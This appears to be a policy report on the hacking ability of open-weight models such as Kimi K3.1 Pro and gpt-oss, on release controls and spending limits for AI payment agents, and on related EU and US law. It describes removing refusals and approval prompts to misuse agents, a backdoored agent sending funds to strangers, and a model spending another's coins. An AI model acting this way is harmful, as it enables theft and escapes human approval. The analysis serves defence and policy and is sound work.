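Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice tasks of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It then compared the model with a similar version without these cuts, using its own test of exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test.

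| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version beat Kimi K3 by 57.2 points and the released version beat it by 47.7, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. As a result, a security team testing its own software gets a tool that fails on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%.

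Moonshot may have started too late to have a larger effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. Programming skill probably also carries over to hacking, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

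In December, AISI found that the released Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. So the filter had not kept the model below the level at which Anthropic thought it necessary to control access. But AISI did not report testing the unfiltered version, so its result does not show how much the filter helped.

Moonshot set a modest goal of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own assessment it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher and the best closed models were further ahead. Under a goal like this, a developer may publish a more capable model whenever anyone else builds a stronger one.

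### Testing what misusers could build

Tests of a model as its developer built it show little about what a misuser could turn it into. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI therefore trained a harmful version of the larger gpt-oss model, which it did not release. It made a version that no longer refused requests, then used its own training methods to make that version as capable as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed a misuser with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

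The model practised hacking on 264 competition challenges in which players break into a program or decode data to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line, security-testing software and a web browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions. After this practice, its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of OpenAI's closed o3 model. No model succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints.

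In most of the failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, made poor use of hints or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These faults had little to do with hacking, and hacking practice did not fix them. This may help explain why Moonshot's filter achieved so little, because a model that already handles long tasks well may need little training in hacking.

Training had more effect in biology, though the harmful version still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's original training, with no clear effect on its scores. Halving the data is much weaker than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, which may be why the results differ.

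OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. OpenAI considers that a model at that level significantly increases the risk of severe harm.

A test like this could miss the danger of theft from smart contracts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. So many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention, but a thief can attack a private copy of a smart contract any number of times and attack the real one only after finding a method that works. A worst-case test for an agent that handles money should therefore allow many attempts and measure how much the agent steals.

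OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. Like Moonshot's goal, this comparison sets a moving standard. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous level, and advised publishers to consider absolute risk as well.

Before training a payment agent, the publisher could set a limit, such as the most money the agent may steal in a standard simulation, and keep to it whatever competitors release.

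Worst-case testing leaves the released model just as useful to honest people, but it delays the release and costs more than many small developers can afford. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release. The results also become outdated. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a simple harness, and anyone can later connect the model to a better one.

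### Choosing what to release, and to whom

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the institute's safeguards researchers rated the available measures by their own best guesses. They considered two of the most important to be filtering the training data and giving auditors full access, so that they can run worst-case tests like OpenAI's. The institute had taken part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, and it published these ratings before Moonshot's filter produced a weaker result. They thought other measures useful too, including staged release and checks on who gets access. A publisher can also set licence conditions or hold back part of the agent. The table compares these four ways of limiting a release:

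| Measure | How it limits harm | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release: a hosted service first, the weights later | Gives testers and defenders a head start | They must wait to run or change the model | Thieves can wait too |
| Gated access: approved users only | Lets the developer refuse or remove users | They must identify themselves, and some won't qualify | Thieves steal accounts, or an approved user leaks the files |
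| Licence: legal conditions on use | Gives the publisher grounds to act against a known offender | They need legal advice and may have to limit their business | Thieves ignore it |
| Withholding the harness or the data | Makes misuse take more work | They have less to inspect and repair | Others rebuild or replace the missing piece |

Moonshot has used staged release twice. It launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to CAISI. CAISI and its British counterpart used the interval to test the model's hacking skills. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. To use it through the service, they had to pay about $12 per million tokens.

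A stage is useful only if testers can finish their work and the publisher is willing to change its plans. For K3.1 Pro, the planned interval was 12 days and ended on November 4. AISI published its comparison with Mythos 5 on December 8, too late to inform the decision.

A longer interval would also let projects scan their contracts with the hosted agent before thieves had private copies. Twelve days might be enough to scan a contract, but perhaps not to move users' money to a repaired one.

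Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to extend the hosted stage. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own server, so nobody could run the model without that server. The user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every word or part of a word, which slows the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

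Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. But access restrictions have failed before. Someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA weights within about a week of their release, and the attackers Symantec caught in 2026 planned to use other people's accounts. Restrictions can also shut out defenders, because many smart contract developers are anonymous and may not want to identify themselves.

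Gating may work better for dangerous data than for a whole model. The specialist documents used in O'Brien and colleagues' attack are available only to people who register. If a filtered model lacks a skill and the material for teaching it is hard to get, each measure makes the other more effective. The combination would offer little protection against known contract thefts, because the records of those thefts are already public.

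Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But a licence's conditions may have nothing to do with crime. iWeaver reports that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2.5 requires very large commercial products, such as those with more than 100 million monthly users, to display the model's name. This condition protects the developer's reputation and business.

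A publisher must be able to recognise its model in someone else's product to enforce any condition. Researchers have developed hidden markers for weights and statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting because people can get round them with some effort, but they can still be useful. They are most likely to help against a company that openly distributes an altered model. The publisher cannot examine a copy that a thief keeps on a private machine.

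Withholding part of an agent limits harm only if that part is hard to replace. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and code but not its training data. Outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch or trace its faults to their source, but a thief can use the weights without the data. A harness is easier to replace than weights. Gervais and Zhou held back A1's code, but their paper describes the system well enough for a capable programmer to rebuild it.

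If a published model proves more dangerous than expected, the publisher can remove the official download and offer a safer version. This slows the spread of the original, and many users may switch to the replacement, but a thief who already has the original has no reason to give it up.

### Controls on the money

Other controls restrict access to the money, so they work no matter what someone has done to the model. Bitcoin Magazine's *Nunchuk Releases Open-Source Tools for Bitcoin Agents With Bounded Authority* describes a shared wallet with one key for the user, one for the agent and one for a co-signer that enforces the user's rules. The agent can make small payments within a daily limit, but larger ones need the user's approval. The user can also set a delay before the wallet signs.

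Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, requires a person to approve each payment on a separate device. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents*, the agent can read balances and draft transactions but cannot move money without this approval, even if an attacker has taken over its software. The article gives no figures for losses prevented.

In the earlier example, a user with 640 USDC in the wallet told an agent to exchange $100 of it for ether. Nunchuk's tools are for bitcoin, but a similar limit of $150 a day on the user's Ethereum wallet would allow that exchange. If a backdoor then made the agent send money to a stranger, the agent could send only $50 more that day and $150 the next. A user who noticed at the end of the second day would have lost $200 instead of $540.

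The limit would not cover USDC that the agent had already given the exchange's contract permission to collect, so a safe wallet has to restrict permissions as well as payments.

With a hardware device, the owner could check the amount and the permission before approving the exchange. That takes a few seconds per trade, but an agent on the most active setting in DX Research Group's trading event would have needed about 48 approvals a day, and a person who receives that many requests may stop reading them. Signing delays suit invoices better than trades, because an order can expire before it is signed. The $100 order expires after ten minutes, so a one-hour delay would make it fail.

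A publisher can make such a wallet the default, which protects people who use the agent without modifying it. This default does nothing to stop someone who wants to steal, as the table shows.

| Control | The owner's $100 exchange | A thief with stolen USDC in another wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Allows the exchange and caps later losses | The thief sets no limit |
| Human signing | The owner can reject a wrong amount or recipient | The thief approves everything, or lets the agent sign |
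| Freeze by the issuer of USDC | Normally has no effect, though a mistaken freeze would block the owner's money | Traps the coins if the issuer acts before the thief exchanges them |
| Identity check at an exchange company | The owner shows identification when selling the ether for dollars | May stop the thief from withdrawing dollars, unless the thief finds a lax exchange or uses a false identity |

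A spending limit applies only to the wallet it is set on, and anyone can create another wallet without one. When a thief's agent attacks a smart contract, the blockchain checks that the thief's signature is valid but does not require a spending limit or a human's approval. The victims' own spending limits don't protect money they have already moved into the contract.

Freezes and identity checks can affect a thief only after the theft. The issuer of USDC has to learn of the theft and identify the right address before it can freeze the coins, while the thief needs only seconds to exchange them for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Large sums are harder to convert. In the earlier example, the exchange's pool held 2,500,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH. A thief who sold 500,000 USDC there at once would receive about 166 ETH instead of 200 at the starting price, a loss of about 17%. Selling more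 slowly could avoid some of that loss but would give the issuer more time to act.

Money stolen through a bank transfer has to arrive in another account, and the bank that holds that account can apply its own limits and identity checks. A thief can't escape these controls just by creating a new wallet. Thieves do get around them with borrowed or fraudulently opened accounts, but they need a supply of these, and a bank can close each one it discovers.

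## What do laws require of people who publish these agents?

Suppose a university group fine-tunes an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters to pay invoices. It publishes the new weights, the harness and 10,000 trajectories on Hugging Face for free, under a permissive licence. A stranger downloads everything, deletes the approval prompts and runs the agent with stolen passwords and private keys. The agent takes $1.5 million from customers of a payment firm and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

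The stranger has committed theft, fraud and unauthorised access to computers, and using an agent is no defence. But the group probably broke no law in the European Union or the United States by publishing the files. Most current AI laws apply to much larger models, and most financial laws apply to businesses that handle other people's money.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for the systems that people build from them. The provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

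The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, even if the data itself is secret.

The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then meet the two lifted duties, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. Protection from hackers does little for weights that anyone can download.

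The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the group's starting model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

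Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If each of the group's trajectories contains 20,000 tokens, one pass through them takes about 10^19 operations, roughly 1/25,000 of that threshold, so the company that made the original keeps the duties for the model. The guidelines are not binding, but they matter because only the Commission enforces these rules, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains.

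Most of the Act also doesn't apply to the agent as a whole, because open-source systems are exempt unless they fall into a regulated category, such as "high-risk" uses. The high-risk list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying invoices. The group would face more legal trouble if the trajectories recorded real people's payments, because the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, has no general exemption for open datasets.

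The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power, on August 2, to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the end of August it had asked more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for information about systemic risk, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

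Huxiu also describes a possible gap in the Act, whose duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. A company might therefore avoid them by keeping a dangerous model in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to rely on this, because the Act may cover some models that their developers never release. The argument is weaker for a company that publishes weights, since giving a model away can count as placing it on the market. A university might still argue that it wasn't engaged in commercial activity.

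### From encouragement to a dispute over Chinese models

In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency advised monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the plan as part of a wider effort to win a race with China by removing obstacles to AI development.

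By the summer of 2026 the administration was intervening more. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

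Nobody could switch off published weights in this way, and US export rules generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. Just Security points out that requiring publishers to check each downloader's identity would avoid this problem only by ending open access.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27 (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the ideas under discussion included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

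Liability for hosting would not affect the university group if it had started from an American model. If it had started from Qwen, Hugging Face might remove the payment agent along with thousands of other adaptations, because checking where each one came from would take more work than deleting them all. Bans would therefore restrict American users more than Chinese developers. An American company could still download the files from a foreign website, but it would be taking a legal risk, which would not deter a thief.

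China has not tried to prevent publication. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude developers who offer no such service. In July 2026, President Xi called for open source and sharing.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

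| Proposal | What it would require | What it would mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Under the July text, publishing a frontier model's weights can require a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The developer would presumably need approval before uploading the weights |
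| SAFE AI Act, Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Tests by government evaluators inside AI companies, and federal safety standards | The government could stop a planned upload but could not recall existing copies |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version Rep. Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, shows how such a law could handle publication. It defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers downloads. It also lists the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, so a company that first offered a model as a hosted service could not simply reuse its old safety tests when it published the weights.

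The July text applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the earlier estimate, the group's starting model was trained with less than a hundredth of that amount. The heavier duties apply to companies that also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a weakness as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

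The definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The stranger's $2 million theft is far below the dollar threshold. Ten thousand thefts of that size would total $20 billion, but a court would have to decide whether they count as a single incident.

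The July text also addresses marginal risk. A developer need not count information that people can easily find elsewhere, as long as they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous advice by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same advice. This rule is close to the pre-AI baseline and would prevent some of the "risk creep". The exclusion covers only information, so it would not settle how to judge the marginal risk of an agent that carries out thefts itself.

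Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A licence suits open release in one respect, because it applies before anyone has a copy. It also lets officials delay a harmless model, and delay is harder on a small publisher than on a large one. The bill's effects would depend largely on how the regulator defined an advanced model.

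Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That rule fits the OpenAI model that spent someone else's test coins better than it fits the payment agent, because in the payment agent's case a stranger intended the theft. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

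### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the university's model is again too small to be covered. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It treats publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it, so a large American company could not avoid those duties by giving its model away.

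Computing used for later training counts towards California's threshold, as Huxiu notes. A group that fine-tuned an open-weight model already above the threshold might therefore have to publish a transparency report, even if its own training cost only a few hundred dollars. The heavier duties would still not apply unless the group also met the revenue threshold.

Laws that assume one company controls a product can cause trouble for open projects, where strangers may change and redistribute the code. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that open-source developers pointed out such problems in recent California proposals and persuaded lawmakers to revise the proposals without abandoning the safety goals. Slater adds that this took technical and legal expertise, which a small university group may not have.

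### Can the victims sue the group?

No American law specifically makes the publisher of an agent pay for thefts that a stranger commits with it, so the victims would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the publisher failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss.

Reasonable care can require more than following common industry practice. A court could look at voluntary standards, such as the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even if few publishers follow them. The victims might argue that a careful group would have checked whether the agent could steal before publishing it. Records of sensible tests would help the group defend itself, though a colleague's message warning that the agent could drain accounts would weaken its case.

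Causation would be harder to prove. Courts often refuse to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. The group could also argue that the stolen passwords caused the loss, or that another free AI agent would have done the same job. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the victims here lost only money. They would have a better case if the group had advertised the agent as a tool for taking over accounts.

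In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a model law that would hold frontier developers strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to others. The proposal would give a company a strong reason to test a model before publishing it, but it could also make open release uninsurable, since the company would be paying for the acts of people it cannot monitor. It targets the makers of the largest models, so it probably would not cover the university group.

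Recovering losses is no easier for victims in Europe. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses. Victims would have to rely on national negligence law.

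The EU's Digital Services Act separately protects Hugging Face, as a company that stores files for others, from liability for illegal files if it doesn't know about them and acts quickly once it does. Hugging Face may not have to remove the payment agent under that rule, because software that a thief has misused is not necessarily illegal. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects websites from many claims over material that users post, but it is unclear whether this covers model weights.

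### What Tornado Cash tells publishers

The closest precedent for publishing software that moves money is Tornado Cash, a group of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ETH, into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. To withdraw, the user provides a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the ability to change the main pool contracts.

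In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list and said that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Americans could no longer legally use it. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because owners can normally keep others from using what they own, and nobody, not even the developers, could keep anyone from using these contracts. The judges also rejected the argument that the code was a contract or a service, because it involved no agreement with another party and no continuing human work. They concluded that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and said that Congress would have to update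 the law if it wanted a different result. They did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction contracts that someone could still change.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to Stone's *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* (2026).

A published agent resembles those contracts in that the group cannot stop anyone from using a copy. But the contracts run on a blockchain without an operator, while each copy of an agent runs on a computer that somebody controls. That person can turn the agent off, and the police can seize the machine. The group can also edit the harness on its own page. A court that accepted the reasoning in *Van Loon* could therefore still find that a particular copy, or the official version, is property.

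The ruling would also give Moonshot little protection if the Treasury sanctioned the company itself, since a company can clearly own property. Moonshot's American users might have a different defence, because the same sanctions law protects the exchange of "informational materials" with foreign countries. Judges relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Whether model weights are informational materials is an open legal question.

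The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, concerns what a developer did beyond writing code. Prosecutors said Storm and his partners ran a website for the service, profited from it and kept it going although they knew criminals were using it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Stone reports that a retrial on those two charges will begin on April 26, 2027.

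Before the first trial, the judge rejected Storm's argument that a money transmitter must control its customers' funds. At least in that court, a developer who arranges transfers for the public could therefore face charges without holding the money. The judge also held that a free-speech right to publish code would not protect the use of that code to commit a crime.

The Justice Department has since narrowed its policy. A senior official said in August 2025 that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that prosecutors would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software that leaves users in control of their money. But the policy has not ended Storm's case, and a later administration could reverse it.

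The university group faces much less legal risk than Storm if it only publishes the files. The risk would grow if it ran a hosted version, took a fee on each payment and kept serving an account after learning that the money was stolen. Someone who operates a service for laundering money faces even more risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog.

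### Who must register and check identities?

Under US law, a business that accepts money from one person and sends it to another is generally a money transmitter. It must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, run a programme against money laundering and report suspicious transactions. The network's 2019 guidance on cryptocurrency distinguishes a person who supplies software from a business that uses the software to transmit money. It does not mention AI agents, but its logic gives fairly clear answers for most of the people in the example:

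| Person or company | Register as a money transmitter? | Check customers' identities? |
|---|---|---|
| University group that only publishes the agent | Generally no | No |
| Website that only stores the files | Generally no | No |
| Person who uses the agent to spend their own money | No | No |
| Company that uses the agent to move customers' money | Generally yes | Yes |
| Payment firm or cryptocurrency exchange | Yes, or hold a banking or similar licence | Yes |

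A company that co-signs payments from a shared wallet, as in Nunchuk's design, can be exempt too. If every payment needs two of three keys, the company can't move the money alone, so the guidance does not treat it as a money transmitter. A publisher could therefore recommend such a wallet without its provider having to register.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Companies that hold or exchange cryptocurrency for customers need a licence, and they must send identifying information with every transfer, however small. The rules do not require identity checks when someone sends coins from one private wallet to another. The stranger could move the $500,000 this way and would usually face an identity check only when selling the coins through a regulated exchange.

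The payment firm may have to repay much of the other $1.5 million. In the United States, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen password within two business days of learning about it usually loses no more than $50 from unauthorised electronic transfers. EU customers have a similar limit of €50 and are generally entitled to a refund by the end of the next business day. Business customers in the United States have weaker protection. These rules give the payment firm a financial reason to stop unusual transfers, whoever published the agent that made them.

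The rules are less clear if a customer willingly gives an agent their password and the agent pays the wrong person. If a customer gives someone access to their account, the US rule treats that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The rule refers to a person, so a bank and its customer could disagree about whether it covers software.

### Should governments restrict publication?

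Slater notes that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed the industry letter asking for targeted measures instead of broad restrictions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. It recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect publishers who meet certain conditions.

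Others would allow publication but require safety work first. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), Anthropic has sent Congress a draft law that would let the government block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

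Masnick (2026) argues on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open models but would prohibit everything that makes them good. The criticism is partly justified, because a developer cannot promise to monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can copy. A law that required either would in effect ban the open release of any model it covered. Requiring tests before release would not amount to a ban, although a model might fail them.

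Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval for every advanced model, whether or not officials have found a danger, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The requirement is easiest to justify for a model that can carry out thefts no available model can, since a mistaken release could not be undone. For a small payment agent that adds little to existing tools, the effort and expense of applying could outweigh any benefit.

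The main objection to all these restrictions is that one country cannot enforce its law on files that people have already copied abroad. If the United States had banned Kimi K3 the day after its release, the stranger could still have downloaded it from a server elsewhere. Just Security also argues that shutting down American open models would probably send the world's developers to Chinese ones without slowing China's progress. Out of the same concern, Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

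The objection is strongest against rules that apply after publication. Before publication, a government can require tests or refuse approval if the developer is within its reach, and the EU can fine a foreign company that does business in Europe. Khawam argues that export controls can also work, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Governments can also regulate the companies that rent out the large servers a model such as K3 needs, and the payment firms and exchanges that thieves use. These measures would not stop a thief from running a small model on a laptop.

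Timing limits what the proposals in Congress could do. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, they will match the best closed models of December 2026 between April and July 2027, about a year before most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect, even if Congress passed it immediately.
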